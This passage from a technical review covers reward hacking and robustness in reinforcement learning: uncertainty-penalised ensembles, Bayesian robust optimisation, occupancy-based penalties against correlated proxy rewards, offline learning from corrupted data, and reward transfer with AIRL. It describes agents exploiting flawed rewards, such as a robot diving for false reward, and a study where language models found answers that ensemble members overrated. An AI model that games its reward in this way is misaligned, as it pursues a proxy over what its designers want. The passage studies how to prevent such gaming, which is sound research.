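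Singha assumes that the average reward error is at most some function of the ensemble's disagreement. The violent gait is a counterexample unless that function allows a large error even when all the reward models agree. In that case, the disagreement is little help in deciding which rewards to trust.

Most of the evidence for uncertainty penalties comes from language models. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), one such study, notes that ordinary ensembles may lack diversity. A language model usually receives one score for a complete answer, whereas a walking robot collects a thousand rewards, and each action changes the states in which it earns later rewards. Gains measured on text are therefore a poor guide to gains on robots.

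### Optimising against a distribution of rewards

An ensemble is a short list of possible reward functions. Bayesian methods go further and give each one a probability, based on prior beliefs and on how well it explains the labels or demonstrations. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced an objective, BROIL, that balances a policy's average return over this distribution against its return under the least favourable rewards:

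$$\max_\pi\; w\,\mathbb E_R[J(\pi,R)] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,R)]$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. With α = 0.9, it is the average return under the least favourable 10% of the distribution. A weight $w$ of 1 gives the ordinary mean, and a weight of 0 gives the CVaR alone.

The 2020 method required finitely many states and actions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted it to continuous control as PG-BROIL. The algorithm repeats four steps:

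1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Calculate the policy's average return under each possible reward function.
3. Identify the reward functions in the worst part of the distribution.
4. Update the policy to improve its return under all the reward functions, with extra weight on those identified in step 3.

With $w$ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a reward function in the worst 5% gets six times the weight it would otherwise have. The robot needs no extra trials, because the algorithm scores the same trajectories under every reward function.

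One of Javed and colleagues' tests used a simulated arm that could move through a region of uncertain value on its way to a target. Each step in the region had an 80% chance of being worth 2 extra points, a 10% chance of costing 2 points and a 10% chance of making no difference. The average gain is 1.4 points, but with α = 0.9 the CVaR is −2. Ignoring the time needed to go around it, the region is worth entering only if

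$$1.4w - 2(1-w) > 0$$

or $w$ is above 0.59. In the experiment, the arm entered the region less often as the researchers lowered $w$.

Two further tests used reward functions inferred from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In the Reacher test, the demonstrations never entered the uncertain region, but that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target during training and testing. The table compares PG-BROIL with methods that use only the most likely or the average reward function.

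| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in border | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In TrashBot, a conservative objective improved performance on the task itself. The most likely reward gave a small positive value to being in the white area inside the border, and a robot trained on it often stayed there instead of collecting rubbish. Many other plausible reward functions gave the white area a negative value, so a policy that had to do well under them too could not succeed by staying there.

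In Reacher, the difference in time at the target is too small to support a conclusion, since each method had only three training runs and the results varied widely. PG-BROIL spent much less time in the uncertain region, but the researchers had supplied a feature that recorded whether the arm was there, and some of the possible reward functions gave that feature a negative weight. Without the feature, none of these reward functions could have penalised the region.

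PG-BROIL therefore depends on a prior that includes the true reward, or something close to it, and gives it enough probability to influence the worst cases. This is plausible for TrashBot because its list of features is short, but it is harder to check for a neural network that computes reward from 17 state variables and 6 torques. According to the 2020 paper, inferring the distribution from demonstrations usually requires solving the whole control task many times.

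Extreme caution can also worsen worst-case performance. On a navigation task, the policy trained with $w$ = 0 did worse than the one trained with $w$ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, probably because the set of worst-case rewards can change abruptly from one update to the next.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers who cannot list the possible rewards may still have a policy that works tolerably well. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used such a policy as a reference to define reasonable proxy rewards and reward hacking. They call a learned reward $\hat R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for $\hat R$ earns less true reward than the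 reference policy.

This definition allows enormous errors in places that the reference policy rarely visits, which is where optimisers tend to find them. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the policy's occupancy measure, the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. Let $J$ be the corresponding average reward per step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi_0,\hat R)}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_0}}-1\right]$$

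where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. The χ² divergence is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does.

The proof splits the standardised learned reward into $r$ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The policy can gain at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ from the remainder. Any larger improvement in the learned reward must come from the true one. To make the guaranteed improvement as large as possible, the agent maximises

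$$J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

In the earlier example of a robot that walks, stands or dives, the reference policy dives 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores a dive at 2 instead of 0. The correlation under the reference policy is still 0.91, which gives λ = 0.062. Always diving has a χ² of 999, which lowers its score from 2 to 0.04, while always walking scores 0.98. The best policy under this objective dives about 0.7% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the reference policy. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the robot dived 96% of the time.

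If the model scores a dive at 10, the correlation falls to 0.28 and the penalty weight λ rises to 0.31. The robot then dives about 2.5% of the time and earns 0.97, which is still better than the reference policy. The guarantee still holds because λ grows with the error, but setting λ requires knowing the correlation with the true reward. A designer who estimated that correlation from 100 of the reference policy's choices would have a 90% chance of seeing no dives. The two rewards would then appear to match perfectly, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

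The bound also requires the new policy to do only things that the reference policy sometimes does. If the reference policy never dives, the χ² divergence of a diving policy is infinite and the bound gives no useful lower limit.

### Why states matter as well as actions

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state. Small differences in these choices can lead to very different outcomes in a long task. Suppose the reference policy makes a walking robot throw itself forward with a probability of 0.1% at each step, and a new policy does so with a probability of 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 per step. Over 100 steps, however, the robot has a 10% chance of falling under the reference policy and a 63% chance under the new one. Comparing the states that the policies visit reveals the difference, because the robot spends far more time on the floor under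 the new policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of blood glucose control, where the learned policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy but left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee that true reward improves. The distinction disappears when a task has only one step, which is how they model chatbot training.

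The occupancy measures of a complex task cannot be calculated exactly, so occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) trains a second network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. It uses this network's output to estimate the divergence, subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the reward, and updates the policy with PPO. Errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

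The experiments used three simulators from Pan and colleagues' study of flawed rewards, a grid world, and a language model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the simulators and the grid world. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
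| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on states and actions prevented this in all four environments, while the KL penalty on actions made almost no difference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. None of the tasks involves a walking robot. The table shows each method's results with the best of several penalty weights, and choosing that weight requires the true reward, so a designer without it would probably get somewhat worse results.

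Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound by optimising against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation. In units of the standard deviation, with $z$ as the improvement in the learned reward, the true improvement is at least

$$r z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}$$

For the robot that always walks, with dives scored at 2, this guarantees a true reward of at least 0.987, compared with 0.980 from the earlier bound and an actual value of 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. A version for rewards built from known features also shows which features the worst-case reward uses, so designers can see which errors the policy is robust to. Both versions need a correlation to start from and a reference policy that covers the desired behaviour.

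### What caution costs

The results of Laidlaw and colleagues roughly measure how much performance is lost by staying close to a reference policy. In traffic, training with a χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. The figure was 86% in glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on visited states alone raised it to 21%. If good behaviour looks very different from the reference policy, a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation may also prevent most of the improvement.

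Caution can also limit what a robot learns, because a robot that avoids every uncertain gait never produces the clips that would show whether the gait is good. A cautious policy may also become unsafe when training resumes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a study of language models, reports that more conservative training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when the models later trained online. The online stage maximised the ensemble's mean reward, and the models quickly found answers that some ensemble members scored too highly. Nobody has shown that the same happens with robots, but the result is a reason to retest a cautious policy after any further training.

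Designers can use the reference policy to find mistakes in the reward instead of using it to restrain the robot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) runs the best policy for the current reward alongside the reference policy, obtains a preference between their trajectories, and fits a correction to the reward. If that comparison would reveal too little, the algorithm chooses the pair of policies it is most uncertain about. A robot that dives for false reward would lose the comparison with an ordinary walker, and the correction would lower the value of diving. The reference policy only has to be good enough to expose the fault, so the final policy can differ greatly from it. But someone has to judge the dive correctly, and a labeller who cannot see the motor torques would still approve the violent gait.

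## Experiments on fixed datasets with corrupted rewards and transitions

Finding a fault in the reward by comparing two policies requires access to a robot or simulator. An offline agent learns only from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so it cannot collect new data if some of these records are wrong.

### Why offline learners are pessimistic

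A critic learns by moving its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target

$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. The data correct this estimate only for recorded actions. For a torque that appears in no record, the critic has to guess, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will favour torques that the critic overrates. An online agent would try the torque and find out. Offline, the mistake remains and spreads to earlier states through $V$.

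Offline algorithms therefore use conservative, or pessimistic, objectives. EDAC and MSG, for example, train several critics and lower the value of actions on which the critics disagree. These critics estimate future reward, unlike the models in a reward ensemble, which estimate immediate reward. But this kind of pessimism assumes that the recorded data are correct.

### Corrupted rewards and corrupted next states

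A wrong reward changes the target by the size of the error. If a walker earns 4 points per step and the sign of one reward is reversed, the target falls by 8. A wrong next state can change the target much more, because it changes $V(s')$, the value of all the reward still to come. With γ = 0.99, a walker in mid-stride has a value of about 400, so if a record falsely shows it lying on the floor, where the value is near zero, the target falls by nearly 400. The false state may also be a physically impossible posture, for which the network's output is arbitrary.

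Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, compared how corrupted rewards and corrupted next states affect the critic's targets on Hopper and Walker2D. They measured the targets' kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Corrupting the rewards hardly changed the distribution of targets, but corrupting the next states gave it heavy tails. Returns were generally lower when the tails were heavier.

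These experiments falsify the recorded next states but leave the robot's physics unchanged.

### The usual test

Most of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot movement. Yang, Zhong and colleagues took its "medium-replay" datasets for HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Hopper, which contain a SAC agent's experience during training. They altered one element (states, actions, rewards or next states) in 30% of the transitions, trained a policy on the altered data, and tested it in the unaltered simulator. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

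Random corruption adds noise on the scale of one standard deviation. Adversarial corruption uses a trained value function to find harmful changes to states, actions and next states, and multiplies the rewards it alters by −1.

That reward attack is weaker than its name suggests. If the 30% of rewards it negates are chosen at random, the average observed reward for any behaviour is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one. Multiplying every reward by 0.4 does not change which policy is best, so the attack adds noise but leaves the ranking of policies correct on average.

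### Uncertainty weighting

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a defence against limited corruption. They measure the total corruption ζ by summing, over all records, how much the corruption changes the reward plus the expected value of the next state. This puts false rewards and false transitions on the same scale.

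In ordinary regression, a false record does the most damage where few other records contradict it. Ye and colleagues therefore divide each record's squared error by a number $\sigma_i^2$ that is larger for unusual records. A record is unusual if two value functions can differ a lot on it while differing little on the rest of the data. Because this comparison itself depends on the weights, the algorithm has to find them by repetition:

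1. Set every $\sigma_i^2$ to 1.
2. Calculate how unusual each record is under the current weights, and divide the result by a constant α.
3. Set $\sigma_i^2$ to that number, or to 1 if the number is smaller.
4. Repeat until no $\sigma_i^2$ more than doubles in a round.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the dataset contains 10,000 records of one posture-torque pair but only one of another. In a simple version with a separate value for each pair, the common records keep their full weight, while the single record keeps about a ninth of its weight.

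The algorithm then works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits the values by weighted regression, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest value after the penalty.

The weights depend on the recorded state and action, not on whether the reward looks wrong. Rare but correct records therefore lose influence too. If a sensor fails in a common posture, the false records it produces keep their full weight.

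### The bound in total corruption

With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Ye and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order of

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{C\,n}} + \frac{\zeta}{C\,n}$$

for $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. $N$ measures the size of the class of value functions. $C$ measures coverage: if two value functions differ by Δ somewhere, their average squared difference over the data must be at least $C\Delta^2$. If two functions can differ only on dives, and dives make up 0.1% of the data, then $C$ is at most 0.001 and the corruption term is at least 1,000 times ζ/$n$.

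The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, even with clean data. The second, the corruption term, shrinks only if total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, $C$ is at best about $1/d$, and Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the corruption term.

The bound is not very informative for the usual test. A walker with a return near 1 over 1,000 steps receives a reward of about 0.001 per step. Reversing the sign of 30% of its rewards causes a total corruption of 0.6 per episode. With ten features, the bound's corruption term is about 6, although regret can never exceed 1.

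The theory also sets α from ζ, which would be unknown in practice. Ye and colleagues instead tuned α in their experiments, which requires a trustworthy way to score policies.

The practical algorithm, UWMSG, adds the weights to MSG. It trains ten critics and uses the spread of their estimates to set each record's weight. Over 12 settings with corrupted rewards or next states, its average return was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG. More than half of the gain came from two HalfCheetah settings. In one of these, with random reward noise, UWMSG scored 7,300 and MSG 4,340, but EDAC scored 7,128 without any weighting. On Hopper with adversarial rewards, the return rose only from 651 with MSG to 751 with UWMSG.

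### Robust implicit Q-learning

Yang, Zhong and colleagues found that an existing algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), already tolerated most kinds of corruption better than the pessimistic ensembles did. IQL trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ and a separate state value $V(s)$, then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each one the weight

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

so that it copies better actions more often. It never searches for the action with the highest estimate, so a false value can only change how strongly the policy copies something that is in the data. Tests of IQL's components suggested that this imitation step contributes most to its robustness.

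In theory, this weighting gives the same policy as a KL penalty of weight $1/\beta$, so a large enough overestimate can still make the policy favour a rare, harmful action.

IQL still failed when next states were corrupted. Yang, Zhong and colleagues changed three parts of it to make robust implicit Q-learning (RIQL), which trains as follows:

1. Rescale all states and next states to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no single measurement dominates.
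2. Train several critics towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, using the Huber loss in place of the squared error.
3. For each record, take a low quantile of the critics' estimates, and train $V$ on it with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, using this quantile in the weights.

For an error $x$ and a threshold δ, the Huber loss is

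$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & |x|\le\delta\\[4pt] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

With a squared error, a target that is wrong by 400 has 400 times as much influence on the critic's update as one that is wrong by 1, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives them equal influence. Yang, Zhong and colleagues prove that the critic still converges to the correct values when the errors have heavy tails, provided the errors average to zero, which they do not if a sensor always errs in one direction.

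Taking a quantile of the critics' estimates solves a problem with the usual IQL, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. This helps with most kinds of corruption, because the estimates differ more on corrupted records and using the lower one reduces the influence of those records. But when next states are corrupted, one critic's estimate may be far too low. Using it in the next targets lowers the estimates again, and they keep falling. If five critics estimate −200, 290, 300, 305 and 310, the minimum is −200 but the 25% quantile is 290.

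With random corruption, RIQL averaged 60.0 across the four kinds of corrupted element, compared with 43.6 for IQL. With adversarial corruption, RIQL averaged 56.2 and IQL averaged 33.1. When all four elements were corrupted at once, removing the Huber loss from RIQL reduced performance more than removing any other single change.

They also prove a bound for ordinary IQL, which limits how much return it loses by training on corrupted data. For $N$ records, a largest reward $R_{\max}$ and a coverage ratio $M$, the corruption term is

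$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

With γ = 0.99, this is smaller than the largest possible return only if $M\zeta/N$ is below 0.000025. The bound therefore cannot explain why IQL copes with wrong rewards in 30% of its training records.

### A Bayesian method on the same test

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. The method learns a distribution of possible returns for each record instead of one number. Additional networks predict the recorded state, action and reward from this distribution and the other parts of the record. TRACER then measures the entropy of the distribution and gives records with high entropy less weight in this part of the training. Raising the entropy by 1 cuts a record's weight to 37% of its previous value. Batches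 of corrupted records usually had higher entropy than batches of clean ones, even without the weighting.

They repeated the RIQL test with UWMSG and TRACER added. The table averages the published scores over the three robots, with four training runs per robot. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards and next states, so corrupting those does not affect it.

| Method | Rewards, random | Rewards, sign reversed | Next states, random | Next states, adversarial |
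|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 39.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 26.6 | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| UWMSG | 52.8 | 36.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| TRACER | 70.4 | 65.0 | 56.5 | 53.8 |

Uncertainty weighting helped MSG with corrupted rewards, but IQL did better without any defence. The weighting made almost no difference with corrupted next states, unlike in Ye and colleagues' own results. EDAC and MSG scored higher with reversed rewards than with random noise, which supports the view that sign reversal is a weak attack.

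TRACER handled corrupted rewards and next states no better than RIQL. Its slightly higher overall averages (61.1 with random and 58.1 with adversarial corruption) came from the tests with corrupted states and actions. Its advantage was larger when states, actions, rewards and next states were all corrupted at once, where it scored 24.5 and RIQL scored 20.3. But behaviour cloning scored 16.0 there, so every method had lost most of its performance.

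### When features outnumber episodes

Ye and colleagues' guarantee requires more data as the number of features grows. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with more features than recorded episodes, where only $s$ features affect rewards and transitions. An attacker may alter a fraction ε of the episodes in any way.

They show that the usual form of pessimism can fail here even with clean data. An algorithm like Ye and colleagues' calculates values and picks the best action in each state, so its penalty has to be large enough in every state that the policy might exploit. Because it is unknown which features matter, the penalty has to cover the worst possible set of features in each state separately. The total penalty can become so large that the guarantee is useless.

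Their alternative fixes a policy before evaluating it. The critic looks for the lowest value at the starting state that is still consistent with the data, and the policy then improves against that critic. If the data cover the behaviour of the best policy, the regret is of the order of

$$H^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$$

given enough episodes, where κ is larger when coverage is worse. The total number of features enters only through a logarithm in the amount of data needed. The regression method behind this result is too slow to use. A faster one replaces $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so that altering 1% of the episodes contributes a factor of 0.32 instead of 0.1. Even then, the critic has to solve a search problem for which Tran and colleagues know no efficient method.

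The factor $H^3$ also makes the bound too loose to be useful for long tasks. Returns in this analysis are at most $H$, so for an episode of 1,000 steps, with κ and $s$ equal to 1, the bound is informative only if fewer than one episode in 10¹² is corrupt.

### The survival instinct

In these tests, robustness means a high score despite false rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that ordinary offline algorithms can score highly without any correct rewards. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL, Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, and a safety benchmark.

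On many datasets, the agents did better than behaviour cloning, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward. The table shows how many steps out of 1,000 the robot stayed up with ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms.

| Dataset | Recorded data | Behaviour cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 93 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
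| Hopper, medium | 457 | 541 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 197 | 345 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker2D, medium | 840 | 895 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 276 | 313 | 923 | 986 | 968 | 968 | 817 |

The task requires more than staying upright. ATAC also generally scored well on the true reward after training with the wrong rewards on the random and medium Hopper datasets and the medium Walker2D dataset.

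A pessimistic agent can learn to keep hopping from wrong rewards because it assigns a low value to leaving the data. Suppose it values any unrecorded situation at −100, γ is 0.99 and all rewards are zero. A policy that leaves the data after 50 steps is worth −61, while one that keeps hopping for 1,000 steps is worth almost 0. If the negated reward is −0.5 per step, the values are −80 and −50, so the agent still learns to keep hopping. Li, Misra and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct.

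Behaviour cloning lacks this incentive because it imitates each action separately, so it may copy a recorded action that leads to a fall a second later. The pessimistic critic assigns a low value to leaving the data and passes that value back to earlier steps, so the agent learns to avoid the action that leads to the fall.

### What the data must contain

Li, Misra and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward under three main conditions. The data must include everything that the best policy does, the algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have what they call a positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

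Expert data have this bias because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Data can also have it when poor episodes end early. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so long recordings mostly show good hopping. The researchers created a similar bias in Meta-World by ending each episode on success and marking it as complete. In the original version, every episode lasts 500 steps, so length does not distinguish success from failure.

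The effect was weaker or absent where these conditions did not hold. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than behaviour cloning, except on the expert data. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2D contain many ways to stay upright, and agents trained on them generally scored lower with wrong rewards than with the true one. Broad coverage helps an agent find a better policy when the reward is accurate, but it also gives the agent more ways to follow a false reward.

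Two details of the experiments make the effect look larger. First, for Hopper and Walker2D, the researchers removed the records of falls before training on wrong rewards. On the random Hopper data, this change alone increased the time the agent trained on the true reward stayed up from 79 steps to 567. It harmed another algorithm, CQL. On the medium Walker2D data with the true reward, the CQL agent stayed up for 991 steps when the falls were included and 130 when they were removed. With a zero reward, it stayed up for 105. Second, the researchers used the true score to tune most of the algorithms separately for each dataset and wrong reward, which a designer without the true reward could not do.

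### A control for corruption tests

A high score after training on corrupted rewards may therefore mean only that the dataset determined the policy's behaviour. This probably explains why the earlier Walker2D policy scored 94 even though its learned reward had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can train the same algorithm on the same data with every reward set to zero. Suppose an agent scores 90 with the true rewards and 84 with corrupted ones. If it scores 20 with zero rewards, the corrupted rewards preserved 64 of the 70 points that the true rewards added. If it scores 80 with zero rewards, they preserved only 4 of 10, and the test is weak evidence of how the algorithm handles corruption. The comparison is fair only if the researchers treat falls the same way in every run and do not tune the settings separately for each reward.

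Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training with random and negated rewards as well, and they turn the results into a measure of the dataset:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}}$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is the estimated best return and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100, the bias is 10 when the worst of the three agents earns 90, and 1.25 when it earns 20. With ATAC, the bias was infinite for the expert datasets of Hopper and Walker2D, so those datasets cannot show whether a defence against corrupted rewards works.

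Behaviour cloning also ignores the rewards, but it is not a substitute for this control. On the medium-replay data for Walker2D, it kept the robot up for 313 steps, whereas ATAC with zero rewards kept it up for 968. On that dataset with noisy rewards, RIQL scored 83 and behaviour cloning scored 16, so RIQL's score combines what the algorithm learned from the rewards with what it gained from pessimism.

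## Experiments that change the physics after the reward is learned

In the corruption tests on fixed datasets, researchers altered the recordings but tested every policy in the original physics. A robot may also have to use a reward learned in one setting while carrying a heavier load or walking with a broken leg. To study this, researchers learn a reward in one simulator, use it to train a new policy in a modified simulator, and score that policy on the true reward.

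### A three-state example

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a room and can run one of two motors. Motor 1 takes it to a charging dock, motor 2 takes it to a corner, and it stays wherever it arrives. The true reward is 1 for every step in the dock and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the dock is worth 10, the corner 0, and the start 9.

Now suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus a shaping term that uses these values as its potential Φ. If the learned reward takes only the state and the action as input, the next state under the old physics, $T(s,a)$, is built into it:

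$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

At the start, running motor 1 gives a learned reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and running motor 2 gives 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. In the dock and in the corner, the learned reward is always 0. The robot therefore correctly runs motor 1. Then somebody swaps the motor cables.

| Choice at the start | Learned return | True return, old cables | True return, swapped cables |
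|---|---|---|---|
| Motor 1 | 0 | 9 (dock) | 0 (corner) |
| Motor 2 | −9 | 0 (corner) | 9 (dock) |

The learned reward still favours motor 1, so a robot retrained with the swapped cables drives into the corner and stays there. More training would not help, because this policy is already the best one for the learned reward.

The mistake happens because the learned reward encodes where each motor used to lead. Shaping alone does not cause it. If the reward used the state that the robot actually reached, the penalty of 9 would apply to whichever motor led to the corner, and the robot would switch to motor 2.

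Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The learned reward in the example is correct for the old cables but not disentangled with respect to a set that includes both ways of connecting them.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

In 2017, Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn disentangled rewards from demonstrations. AIRL trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert is

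$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a potential that absorbs shaping. Training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish them from the expert's transitions.
3. Give the agent the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $f - \ln\pi(a\mid s)$, and update the policy.
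4. Repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.
5. Discard $h$, and use $g$ to train a new policy under the new physics.

When the agent imitates the expert perfectly, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In the maximum-entropy framework that AIRL uses, this is the expert's advantage function. This reward encourages the agent to copy the expert's actions even when they no longer work. Splitting $f$ is meant to separate the goal from the preference for those actions. In the example, ignoring the entropy bonus, the ideal split has $g$ equal to 1 in the dock and 0 elsewhere, while $h$ takes the values 10, 0 and 9. A robot trained on $g$ alone would find the dock with either set of cables.

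Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state. Walker2D's charge for large torques breaks this condition.
- The learned reward $g$ also depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic and link all the states. Two states are linked if the robot can reach both from some state in one step, and links can form chains.
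- The expert acts optimally, and training reaches its optimum.

The links limit how much shaping a state-only reward can contain. Suppose the robot in the example can also stand still, so that it can reach all three states from the start in one step. If the dock and the corner had different potentials in the fit, the reward at the start would have to differ between the motors. A state-only reward cannot do that, so all three potentials must be equal, and the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

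Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics. This is too strong, because Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 that shaping that uses the actual next state cancels out under any dynamics.

### The maze and the disabled ant

The first test used random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ could depend only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage function. Under new dynamics, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, but the state-action reward led to performance little better than random.

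In a second test, a point had to move through a small maze to a goal. A wall forced it to go left during reward learning and right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led to policies that reached the goal consistently. The state-action rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. Policies transferred directly from the old maze using generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which imitates an expert without recovering a reward, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method for learning rewards, scored about −41.

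In the third test, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran sideways. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. When they trained a new policy on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a way of moving that no demonstration had shown.

| Method | Mean score of the disabled ant over five runs |
|---|---|
| Policy copied with GAIL | −58.8 |
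| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |

The ant learned a new gait from the transferred AIRL reward, but earned only 41% of what it earned when trained on the true reward. Both policies were trained with the same optimiser, so the learned reward was either partly wrong or harder to optimise. Comparing AIRL with GAN-GCL is little help in judging transfer, because GAN-GCL did badly even in the original tasks.

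The state-only restriction also worsens imitation when the physics stays the same. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 at imitating the expert when the reward could depend on actions, but 892 when it could not. A designer therefore has to choose between a reward that fits the demonstrations closely and one that is more likely to keep working if the physics changes.

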